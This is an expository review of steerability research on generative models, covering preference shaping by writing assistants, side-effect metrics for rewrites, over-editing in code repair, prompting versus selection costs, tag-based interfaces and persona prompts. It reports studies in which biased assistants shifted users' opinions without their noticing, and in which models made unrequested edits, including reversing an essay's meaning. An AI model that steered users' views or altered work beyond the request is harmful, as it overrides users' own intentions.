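The designer didn't ask for the cottage beside her lighthouse, but she likes it. If she keeps it, she prefers the result to what she described. Perhaps she wanted the shore to look inhabited all along and left that out of the prompt, in which case the model met an unstated intention. Or perhaps she wanted a bare coast until she saw the cottage and changed her mind. Either way she has a better poster, but that doesn't make the model more steerable. Steerability depends on whether she could have got rid of the cottage if she had disliked it. If she could, she steered by choosing to keep it; otherwise she was just lucky to like what the model gave her.

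A user who recognises what she wants only when she sees it is steering if the output fits a standard she already had. Recognition doesn't prove this, because she might have felt the same about another output if the model had shown her that one first. Kim and colleagues distinguish discovering an intention from constructing one, and they acknowledge that they model only discovery, since their simulated users can adopt only wishes they were already disposed to have. Their real users rarely reversed themselves, but this doesn't show that they discovered their intentions, because someone who took all her wishes from the model and stuck to them wouldn't reverse herself either. Researchers could test this by showing people the same options in different orders. If the order didn't affect their choices, the standard was probably theirs. Research on fixation suggests that it would have some effect.

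Experimental evidence indicates that a system's suggestions can change what a user wants to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's side affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterward.

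*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) also found, in two further experiments with 2,582 people, that biased autocomplete moved participants' attitudes toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* adds that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text, that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in themselves, and that warning them before or afterward didn't prevent it. The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments show that suggestions can change preferences, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

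*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a way this could happen. When suggestions appear at the cursor, writers retrieve ideas from memory less and evaluate and elaborate on the assistant's ideas more. They can still apply their own standards and reject a suggestion, but the assistant has selected the ideas they are judging.

This complicates any measure of steerability because the reward function is no longer fixed. Let $r_0$ be what a writer wanted before she used the assistant and $r_1$ what she wanted afterward. Her post may score well on $r_1$ and badly on $r_0$. If we use $r_1$, the assistant gets credit for changing her mind, but if we use $r_0$, every change of mind counts as a failure, including the designer's when she learns what the committee did to Taylor. The designer changed her mind because of a fact that bears on the toast, and she can say which. Most of the participants didn't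 know they had changed their minds, so they couldn't have explained why.

The user's approval doesn't show which kind of change occurred. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that developers rely heavily on preferences revealed by behavior such as clicks, and that these may be misinformed or adapted to people's circumstances. Telling users about the influence and seeing whether they object isn't enough either, since the participants who received a warning shifted anyway. Asking what users would have wanted with a different assistant is more informative. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers chose which side each assistant would argue. To the extent that a participant's final opinion depended on that choice, a post expressing that opinion matched an intention the researchers had helped shape.

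The same problem could arise in training. Kim and colleagues reward a model for each requirement that a simulated user adopts. This is safe enough when the user can adopt only what she was already inclined to want. If a developer used that reward with real people, the model would get as much for giving them a preference as for helping them discover one.

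## Changes of the wrong size and changes nobody asked for

If a user's goal stays fixed, we can ask how an output misses it as well as by how much. Suppose the festival has a children's leaflet about the lighthouse, some 500 words long, and the designer asks a language model to rewrite it for teenagers. The new text must stay the same length to fit the old panel. The model returns more than 900 words that are harder to read, but not quite hard enough. It changed the reading level too little, which is miscalibration, and it changed the length, which is a side effect. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measure these two errors separately in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*.

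### Texts as points in a space

They pick features that a program can measure and put each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every text becomes a point with one coordinate per feature. The source text is at $\mathbf{z}_0$, the user's goal at $\mathbf{z}^*$ and the model's output at $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert_2$$

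The line from the source to the goal represents the change that the user requested. Write $e_\parallel$ for the length of the part of the miss, $\mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}}$, that lies along this line, and $e_\perp$ for the length of the part at right angles to it. Then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert_2} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{e_\perp}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert_2}$$

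Miscalibration is the error relative to the change the user requested, and orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is the error relative to the change the model actually made. All three numbers are best at zero.

For the leaflet, let the first coordinate be reading difficulty and the second length. The source is at (0.2, 0.3), the goal at (0.6, 0.3) and the output at (0.5, 0.6). On the scales that Chang and colleagues use, the designer wanted to go from a fifth-grade text to roughly a ninth-grade one at about 510 words, and she got an eighth-grade text of about 940 words. The miss is (0.1, −0.3), so

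$$\text{steering error} = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.71$$

The model fell a quarter short of the requested change in difficulty. Orthogonality is harder to interpret because it depends only on the angle between the requested and actual changes. It is the sine of that angle, which is 45 degrees here. If the model had moved each feature by 0.03 instead of 0.3, the leaflet would have grown by only 43 words, but the orthogonality would still be 0.71. A model that returns the leaflet unchanged has a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects.

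### Giving rare requests equal weight

The main experiment used reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed rules measured all of them, since the mistakes of a human or AI judge could have looked like steering errors. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade that a text suits:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

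The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

Chang and colleagues drew 64 source texts, spread over the whole space, from 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages of novels and plot summaries. They gave each text 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of the four features by between 0.1 and 0.7 and leave the fourth alone. They used a template to put the goals into words, with "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5.

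The benchmark's goals were drawn evenly because people often ask for text that is longer and more formal, but seldom for text that is shorter and more formal. In a benchmark built from real chats, failing at the rare combination would barely lower a model's score. Drawing goals evenly exposes that failure, but the average score no longer predicts how often ordinary users will be disappointed.

### What the models got wrong

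Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a random level for every feature. GPT-4.1 did best on a single try, at 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Orthogonality hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median of any model, at 0.718, while moving in a random direction in a space of four features would give about 0.91.

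Chang and colleagues attribute most of the error to side effects, as the 2024 workshop paper *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* had already done. The orthogonality figure of 0.718 doesn't quite establish this, because each request asked for changes to three features at once, so the figure mixes side effects with uneven compliance. Suppose the designer asks for a text that is 0.4 harder and 0.4 longer, and the model makes it 0.4 harder but leaves the length alone. The orthogonality is again 0.71, although the model hasn't changed anything she wanted to keep.

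Requests to change reading difficulty but not formality provide cleaner evidence. When Llama 3.3 70B made a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal as well. It also did worse on requests that went against this tendency, with a median error of 0.535 when asked to move the two features in opposite directions (for example, harder to read but less formal), compared with 0.404 when asked to move them in the same direction. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

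### Prompts, repeated samples and training

Side effects occurred in the main experiment even though the requests told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. The researchers also tried other prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Some asked the model to propose edits before rewriting, and some gave concrete advice, such as to combine short sentences. Removing the ban on other changes and adding such advice lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, perhaps because the ban had led the model to change too little. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

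Choosing the best of many samples, or best-of-N, worked better. Llama 3.1 8B answered each request up to 128 times, and a program with access to the goal kept the answer with the lowest steering error. With four tries, the median error was 0.404 and the median orthogonality was 0.673, so this small model did better than every larger model did with one try.

This shows that better outputs were available. Choosing among samples doesn't change the model, so everything it returns was already in the producible set. At least part of the error on a single try is therefore part of what Vafa and colleagues call the steerability gap. But the better outputs were rare. A rewrite with a 1% chance on each try has a 4% chance of turning up in four tries and a 72% chance in 128. Doubling the number of tries never reduced the median error by more than 0.031, so the median error must still have been at least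 about 0.25 at 128 tries. Some of the remaining error may come from goals that no rewrite could meet. Sampling can't confirm this, because an output that never turns up may still be available.

Reinforcement learning can make such rare outputs more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that grew as the steering error shrank. They simplified the task to two features, reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them, so here orthogonality does measure side effects alone. These are the averages over 1,024 requests about texts that the model had not seen in training:

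| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 samples | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the steering error cut it by 60% through better calibration. The untrained model's miscalibration of 0.986 is about what a model would score by changing nothing, and for 135 of the 1,024 requests it copied the source text. The trained model stopped copying, but its orthogonality was slightly higher. (The paper's text gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, but its table lists that figure for the best of 128 samples.) Rewarding only low orthogonality nearly eliminated side effects but produced a miscalibration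 of 1.463, worse than leaving every text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also conclude that training helped the model to control the two features independently, but their figures allow a less favorable reading. On requests to change both features, the difference in orthogonality between moving them in the same direction and moving them in opposite directions shrank from 0.114 to 0.005 after training. This was mainly because the same-direction requests got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the opposite-direction requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

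In one example, which the researchers chose for its large improvement, the trained model did separate formality from reading difficulty. The request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model turned a friend called "x" into "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". It raised the average word length from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which adds about seven school grades to the reading level. The trained model also used longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables, but it roughly offset their effect by shortening the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

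### How far to trust the four features

The formulas are crude, as another of the trained model's rewrites shows. Asked to make a celebrity news story much more informal, the model wrote that a singer was "totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the rambling new sentences averaged 33 words instead of 23. By the formula, this rise is a side effect, though readers might not find the slangy version harder to read.

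To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare source texts with their rewrites. It agreed with the formulas about the direction of change 67% of the time for vocabulary, 73% for difficulty and formality, and 84% for length, where guessing would give 50%. The formulas track something recognisable, though rather loosely, and a small language model's judgments are not very reliable.

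Measuring only crude features of a text can also hide failures. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes three levels of control: a general quality, such as enthusiasm; the way a text expresses that quality; and specific details of the wording. It warns that success at a coarse level doesn't guarantee success at a finer one. For example, a leaflet could match the designer's chosen formality score exactly and still sound bureaucratic.

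Side effects also appear when a language model judges the text instead of a formula. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models for humour, persuasiveness and other qualities at five levels, then had GPT-4.1 compare the outputs in pairs. They scored each model by the correlation between the requested levels and the judge's ranking, where 1 means a perfect match. For humour in stories, Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.81 when humour was the only request and 0.36 when the prompt also set a fixed level of persuasiveness. Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and Qwen3 14B only from 0.92 to 0.90.

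Features also interfere with each other when a judge scores the outputs, but how much depends heavily on the model. The correlation measures only the order of the outputs, so a model that was far too funny at every level could still get a perfect score. The experiment therefore supports Chang and colleagues on interference but does not measure miscalibration.

A user can legitimately want to change a text's difficulty without changing its formality, though it may be unfair to expect a model to separate qualities that go together in ordinary writing. The Reddit rewrite shows that it is sometimes possible. The correlation also can't explain most of the error, since Llama 3.3 70B's median was 0.404 even when the request followed the correlation. It is less clear how many of the goals were reasonable. Chang and colleagues assume that every goal is feasible, but a goal drawn at random may require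 doubling the length of an anecdote without making its vocabulary more varied. Giving the same requests to professional editors would show how much of the 0.452 a skilled person could avoid.

"Slightly" has no exact size either, and a model could reasonably read it as 0.05 or 0.25. The researchers allow for this by sorting both goals and outputs into the same bins, with boundaries at 0, ±0.2 and ±0.5, but they still expect some miscalibration because the words are vague. Vague wording doesn't excuse side effects, because the right change in a feature that the user wants left alone is zero. But the bins may exaggerate small side effects. Because there is a boundary at zero, a leaflet that grew by ten words could count as slightly longer.

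### Evidence from newer models

The models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier. Its public code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, lists a few more that the researchers tried, such as Gemma 3 and Phi-4, but none from 2026. Later experiments show that newer models still make changes that users didn't request, but these experiments use different tasks, so they can't show whether a current model would still have a steering error near 0.45.

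The clearest example comes from code, where we can know exactly how small the right change is. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to fix them. The ideal repair reverses the bug, which in half the cases means changing a single token. In one function with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Both its version and the one-line repair passed all the tests.

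Their main measure is the share of the code that a model changes beyond what the ideal repair requires. It averaged 0.195, or about a fifth of the function. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting fixed 82% of the functions, but its excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. This measure is better founded than a readability formula because it matched the majority view of three experienced programmers in 97% of the cases where they clearly favored one repair as more faithful to the original. Some large repairs were legitimate alternatives, but the researchers inspected 100 of them and found unnecessary edits in about 82% of those they could judge.

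When Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131, and the models fixed slightly more of the bugs. This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, who got little from prompting. Newer models may obey such instructions better, but the tasks also differ. A programmer can fix a bug and leave every other line alone, whereas making a leaflet harder to read means rewriting most of its sentences, which can also change its length and formality. Training gave more consistent results across the two studies. With reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues reduced the excess to 0.050 on kinds of bugs that the model had not trained on.

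A model can still change the meaning of prose when the user asks for very little. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student argued that America may not be ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the student's conclusion.

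The students had also revised their own essays, so this experiment has the human comparison missing from Chang and colleagues' work. The students' revisions changed the meaning less, and in various directions, while the models moved the essays in the same direction, much as Llama drifted toward formality. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which included an expert's comments on each essay. Some comments were about content, so a model that acted on them would change the meaning even when told to correct only grammar. The experiment also used the developers' smaller, cheaper models.

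Each of these experiments measures a single request, but unrequested changes can accumulate over a long job. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 fields, from crystallography to music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few and severe rather than spread evenly, so a user who checked a handful of passages after each round could easily miss them.

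## What it costs to steer with prompts, selection and direct controls

Someone who delegates a long editing job can find the few severe errors by checking every passage, but the checking can eventually take longer than doing the job herself. Whether steering is worthwhile depends on the effort, meaning the time, skill, computation and design work, needed to reach an acceptable result. The user spends the time and supplies most of the skill. The application builder designs the interface and usually pays for the computation, though the user may end up covering that cost through a subscription. The model developer pays for the training that enables a model to respond to a plain request or a sketch. Saving effort for one of them can mean more for another. For example, an application that returns four pictures per prompt instead of one may save the user some prompts, but it roughly quadruples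 the computation for each prompt.

### When it is quicker to draw

Suppose the designer needs a small lighthouse for the festival tickets, and drawing it by hand would take her 12 minutes. With an image model, she makes six attempts. Each takes a minute and a half, including writing the prompt, waiting and looking at the result. She then spends 4 minutes correcting the best picture by hand:

$$6 \times 1.5 + 4 = 13 \text{ minutes}$$

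She would have finished a minute sooner without the model. In general, $n$ attempts of $a$ minutes each and $c$ minutes of correction beat $h$ minutes of work by hand only if $na + c < h$. Here a rather small improvement is enough to change the answer:

| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| Each attempt takes 10 seconds less | 12 minutes |
| One attempt fewer | 11.5 minutes |
| Half as much correction | 11 minutes |
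| A sketch adds 30 seconds to each attempt but halves their number | 10 minutes |

A model that can produce a more beautiful lighthouse saves the user time only if she gets an acceptable picture sooner or has less to correct.

These sums assume that the attempts lead to a usable picture. If they don't, she has to draw the lighthouse anyway, after losing the time she spent on prompts. Let $p$ be the chance that five attempts give her something she can correct in 4 minutes. Her average time is then

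$$7.5 + 4p + 12(1-p) = 19.5 - 8p$$

which is under 12 minutes only if $p$ is above 0.9375. So even with one attempt fewer, the model saves her time only if it fails less than once in sixteen jobs. The threshold is much lower for someone who can't draw, because her alternative may be to hire an illustrator.

### How many prompts it takes

Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, measured part of the effort of prompting. They defined steerability as the expected number of prompts people need to complete a task adequately, so a lower number means a more steerable model. Their data came from an online game in which players saw a target picture and tried to produce something similar with Stable Diffusion 2.1. After each prompt, the player saw the new picture and a similarity score from 0 to 100. Between March and May 2023, players submitted 51,026 prompts for 191 targets, and players averaged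 about nine prompts per target.

To estimate the expected number, Vodrahalli and Zou sorted the scores into five bins and counted how often a player went from each bin to each other bin with the next prompt. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. If $P_{ij}$ is the chance of going from bin $i$ to bin $j$, the expected number of further prompts from bin $i$ is

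$$t_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\, t_j$$

with $t = 0$ for the top bin, which covers scores from 81 to 100. They found the answer by simulating many runs of the chain.

Suppose scores are sorted into low, middling and high bins. After a low score, the next prompt scores low 60% of the time, middling 30% and high 10%. After a middling score, the chances are 20%, 50% and 30%. Let $t_{\text{low}}$ and $t_{\text{mid}}$ be the average number of further prompts a player needs to reach a high score from each of the lower two bins. Then $t_{\text{low}} = 1 + 0.6\,t_{\text{low}} + 0.3\,t_{\text{mid}}$ and $t_{\text{mid}} = 1 + 0.2\,t_{\text{low}} + 0.5\,t_{\text{mid}}$, which gives about 5.7 prompts from a low score and 4.3 from a middling one.

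The chain has no memory, so it can't represent a player who learns from her mistakes or runs out of ideas. It also assumes that players who quit would have continued like those who persisted. The average score rose from 51.9 on the first prompt to 70.3 on the last, which is still below the top bin, so many players must have stopped before reaching it. If those players quit because they were making no progress, the true number of prompts is higher than the chain's estimate.

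The game was also easier than ordinary use in some ways. Players got a score every time, and the researchers had tried 50 seeds for each target and kept the one that came closest. But some targets were real photographs, which the model might have been unable to reproduce with any prompt, so the measure mixes the steerability gap with the producibility gap. The score was a fair but imperfect stand-in for human judgment. It had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings that 140 paid players gave their own pictures, and using those ratings instead changed the steerability results little.

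Players mostly made small changes to their own previous wording. These changes raised the score 48.6% of the time, left it about the same 10.2% of the time and lowered it otherwise. Different players reached high scores with quite different prompts. Pictures of cities and nature took fewer prompts than fantasy scenes and art. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest as one explanation that prompts for AI art often name particular artists and styles, which most players wouldn't know.

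*Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 user study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, found a similar difficulty with text. According to Vafa and colleagues' summary, people who weren't AI experts struggled to make systematic progress when designing chatbot prompts.

Both studies used models that are now outdated, but later experiments with newer models didn't show that the difficulty had gone away. In the 2025 copying task, rewriting a prompt was still an unreliable way to get closer to the goal. Some of the effort clearly depends on the prompt writer's skill. When Vodrahalli and Zou had GPT-4 play their game, it needed no more prompts than people did for any category of picture, and it kept improving for about 15 rounds. This may not mean that a language model could take over the designer's prompting, because GPT-4 had access to the target and the score, while a model rewriting her prompts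 has no access to the poster she imagines.

### Choosing instead of rewriting

Vafa and colleagues tried a method that requires less of the user. She writes one prompt, and the system shows her two variations of the resulting picture. She picks one or keeps the current picture, and gets two new variations. After four rounds, she has made five attempts, the same number as someone who rewrites her prompt each time.

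They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes a picture from a prompt and an array of random noise, $z$. To get variations of a picture, they mixed a little new noise, $\epsilon$, into the old:

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + s^2}}$$

The scale $s$ sets the size of the change, while the prompt stays the same. The denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. At $s = 0.1$, the old noise has a weight of 0.99 and the new noise a weight of 0.11, so the picture should change little. At $s = 0.5$, the weights are equal, and at $s = 1$, only the new noise remains.

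If the scale of the changes is too small, the user can't get far in four rounds, and if it is too large, she loses what she liked. Vafa and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to choose a scale for each round from ten values between 0.1 and 1. Training with real people would have been expensive, so a program simulated the user. It always chose the option that DreamSim, the similarity program, rated closest to the goal picture. The reward was the gain in similarity to the goal from the first picture to the last.

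The system chose scales by Thompson sampling. For every combination of round and scale, it kept the average reward so far. Before each simulated session, it drew a random value around each average, and in each round it used the scale with the highest value. The standard deviation of these values was $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ trials, so it fell from 1 for an untried scale to 0.1 after 99 trials. An untried scale therefore had a good chance of a trial, while a scale with a long record of poor results rarely got another. Training took 60,000 sessions of nine pictures each, so whoever builds the tool has to generate about 540,000 pictures. The finished system uses only the learned scales and has no access to the user's goal.

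In the experiment, 500 people copied either pictures made from ordinary captions or geometric tile patterns. These are the results, with DreamSim as the judge:

| | Captioned pictures: average gain | Captioned pictures: improved | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing variations, without training | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
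| Choosing variations, with training | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

Choosing with trained scales more than doubled the average gain on both kinds of picture, and each difference from rewriting is more than twice its standard error. The training's contribution is less certain. On the captioned pictures, training added 0.013 to the average gain, only a little more than the standard error of that difference. Real people made the choices, but the program that scored the results also supplied the reward during training.

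A bigger reservation is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model and may respond unusually badly to prompts. In the paper's appendix, people who rewrote their prompts for newer models raised their average similarity from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. That gain of 0.056 is about the same as the best method achieved on captioned pictures with the old model. The models and participants differed, so this doesn't show that choosing has no advantage, but someone should repeat the experiment on a current model before expecting choosing to double the gain.

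Choosing works surprisingly well given how little information each choice carries. Three options in each of four rounds give $3^4 = 81$ possible sequences of choices, enough to answer about six yes-or-no questions, and a single sentence can convey more than that. The choices can still help because they concern details that the first prompt left out, such as exactly how the tiles interlock, and the user doesn't have to describe them. But if her first prompt omits the red band on the lighthouse, she may never see a variation that has one. Vafa and colleagues didn't let people revise their prompts between choices, and a tool that allowed both would probably do better.

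Showing more options gets more information from the user, but her work grows faster than the information. Eight variations instead of two would let her choose among nine pictures instead of three, which doubles the information in each choice but gives her four times as many new pictures to inspect. When a program chooses, as in best-of-N sampling, more options require more computation but no extra work from the user.

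### What sketches, masks, sliders and tags add

The designer can also give the system a rough sketch showing the tower's position, height and width. A sketch conveys dusk or a solemn mood poorly, so she would normally combine it with a prompt.

The region she marks for inpainting is called a mask. If she masks the cottage, the application can copy every pixel outside the mask from the original, so the tower can't change. A written request to leave the tower alone might not work. But the mask doesn't specify what should replace the cottage, and if she draws it too tightly, the cottage's shadow stays on the grass.

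With a slider, a user can set reading difficulty to a particular school grade instead of depending on what a model takes "slightly harder" to mean. But if the first half of the slider's range produces nearly all of the change, she has to try out positions just as she would have tried out wordings. The slider may also change features she wanted to keep. In *Nine Potential Pitfalls when Designing Human-AI Co-Creative Systems*, Buschek, Mecke and colleagues (2021) imagine a face editor that can't make a person bald without also making the face look male. They also warn that many separate sliders can be a bottleneck for creative work compared with the brushes in an ordinary image editor.

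Tags split the user's intention into short pieces that stay on the screen. In a long chat, the intended audience might appear only in the second message. To change it, the user has to write another message and hope the model gives it priority over the old one. With a tag that reads "Audience: new employees", she can replace the last two words and generate again.

### Making slides with tags

*Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentTagger, a tool of this kind for making slide presentations with the language model GPT-4o. Users arrange tags in groups for narrative, visual style and source material. They can type tags, drag in documents and pictures, or ask for suggestions. Each tag has a menu of alternatives with previews, and a slider that runs between opposites, such as a text-heavy layout and one with large images.

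Twelve employees of a large software company tried IntentTagger. After a 20-minute introduction, each made two six-slide presentations for teenagers, one about Marie Curie and one about Nikola Tesla, with ten minutes for each. They made one with IntentTagger and the other with the chat assistant and layout gallery in Microsoft PowerPoint, in random order. Participants rated IntentTagger higher on all nine questions. On a six-point scale, its average rating was 2.67 points higher for control over the result, 2.33 for efficiency and 1.83 for how easily they could communicate their intentions.

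Tags may not be the main reason for these large differences. When participants asked the chat assistant for six slides, it gave them 20. When they rephrased the request, it gave them much the same 20 again or replied that it didn't recognise the wording. None of them got it to produce a shorter presentation. In effect, the study compared a system that could follow the request with one that couldn't, so a chat window connected to IntentTagger's own slide generator would have been a fairer comparison. Participants also rated efficiency themselves and had a fixed ten minutes for each task, so the study can't show that tags save time.

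In a third task, each participant used IntentTagger to make seven slides about a hobby. Ten of the twelve began with an ordinary prompt, which the system split into tags. On average, participants finished in under nine minutes, with 17.5 active tags and 2.8 versions of the slides. Nearly three-quarters of the active tags came from the system's suggestions, although participants often changed the wording. So even with direct controls available, they steered mostly by describing the subject once and then choosing from the suggestions. Several said the suggestions included things they hadn't thought of.

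None of the participants used the slider to steer. Some moved it to see what the opposite of their choice would look like, and a few said it made them think harder about what they wanted. That may be useful, but a slider is meant to help people steer.

### When another control means more work

One feature that participants missed was a lock. Having found a colour she liked, a participant could lose it the next time the system generated the slides. "I want to be able to anchor it," one of them said. A simple calculation shows how much a lock can save. Suppose a slide has three features, and each has an even chance of coming out right whenever the system generates it. Without locks, all three have to come out right at once, which has a chance of $1/8$ and takes 8 attempts on average. If the user can lock each feature once it is right, the average is

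$$\frac{3}{1-\frac12} - \frac{3}{1-\frac14} + \frac{1}{1-\frac18} = \frac{22}{7} \approx 3.1$$

attempts. At a minute and a half per attempt, the locks save her about seven minutes, and clicking them takes a few seconds.

A lock is valuable because it preserves work already done. Buschek and colleagues describe how a system can undo such work in what they call "conflicts of territory," where a user replaces some words in a generated text and the system later changes them back because the model assigns her words a lower probability. Their paper lists hypothetical problems they brainstormed and doesn't report an experiment, but IntentTagger's participants ran into something close to this one.

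Two more of their problems concern the user's attention. A photo editor may show so many variants, in such small previews, that choosing becomes a burden. A music program may keep offering melodies until the composer spends her time listening to them instead of working out her own. In both cases, the user has to spend time and attention examining proposals that the system generates easily. A few IntentTagger users found its suggestions cluttered, although Gmeiner and colleagues had designed it to show suggestions only on request, which let users decide when to look.

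A control also has to work reliably enough for people to learn it. Park and colleagues looked back on four of their own laboratory studies, two of which offered designers an image tool that accepted scribbles and handwritten notes as well as text. Some designers kept to text prompts, citing their experience with them. In the study with a working tool, scribbles sometimes produced pictures that didn't match, and participants couldn't tell whether the system had misinterpreted the drawing or had interpreted it correctly and still produced something else. They could trace the effect of text more easily. When a sketch fails this way, the designer loses the time spent drawing it and needs more time to work out what went wrong.

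Practice can help with this. In the same study, participants who warmed up on a task with text, scribbles and notes used a wider range of inputs later. Park and colleagues were reflecting on their methods, so they give no figure for the effect. But learning a control takes time, and whether it is worth it depends on how often someone will use the control. If a control takes 20 minutes to learn and saves 2 minutes per picture, a designer makes up the time after ten pictures, but a volunteer who makes one poster a year is better off typing a prompt.

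Giving users more control can lead to the same problem. Some participants in a study by Gmeiner and colleagues wanted to define their own groups of tags, because different presentations call for different groups. The researchers hesitated, since users would then have to think about how they work and arrange the interface to match before they could make a slide. Where people put a tag hadn't mattered much in the study. One participant put the number of slides under visual style and another put it under source material, and both got seven slides.

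Small corrections may not be worth making through any steering mechanism. If a slide gives the wrong year for Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, typing the right one takes a few seconds, while regenerating the slide takes longer and may change something else. IntentTagger's prototype had no full slide editor, and participants could not edit the slides' text and images directly. Gmeiner and colleagues want future tools to combine generation with ordinary editing, and to suggest editing by hand when steering becomes more tedious.

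## Steering by altering the model

The designer can't correct a chat character's answers by hand, as she could a wrong date on a slide, because they go straight to visitors. Suppose the festival's website needs a character called Nell, the lighthouse keeper's six-year-old daughter, who talks with children about the harbour. The designer describes Nell's manner beforehand in a system prompt. A boy asks Nell what temperature iron melts at, and she answers 1,538 degrees Celsius.

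Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give this reply as an example of what happens when a language model plays a six-year-old. In another of their examples, a medical assistant told to refuse all non-medical questions explains quantum mechanics. They attribute this behavior to post-training, which makes helpful, well-informed answers so probable that the model often gives them even when the system prompt calls for something else.

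### How far a prompt moves a persona

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues measure this kind of resistance in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024). They define prompt steerability as how far prompting alone can shift the distribution of a model's behaviour from its baseline. To find the baseline for a trait such as agreeableness, they show the model statements that an agreeable or a disagreeable person might make and ask whether it would say them. They then put $k$ other statements about the trait into the system prompt, as principles to follow, and ask again.

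Let $p$ be the baseline distribution and $p_k^+$ the distribution after $k$ statements in favour of the trait. Let $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ describe a model that always answers for the trait and one that always answers against it. The steerability index toward the trait is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat p^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+, \hat p^-)}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The index away from the trait, $\gamma_k^-$, is the same with the two ends swapped.

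Suppose, to simplify, that each distribution is a single number, and a model sides with agreeableness 80% of the time. One agreeable principle raises this to 90%, for an index of 0.1, and one disagreeable principle lowers it to 30%, for an index of 0.5. The model looks five times as steerable toward disagreeableness, but it could have moved at most 0.2 toward agreeableness. A low index can mean that the prompt has little effect on the model or that the model already behaved almost as intended.

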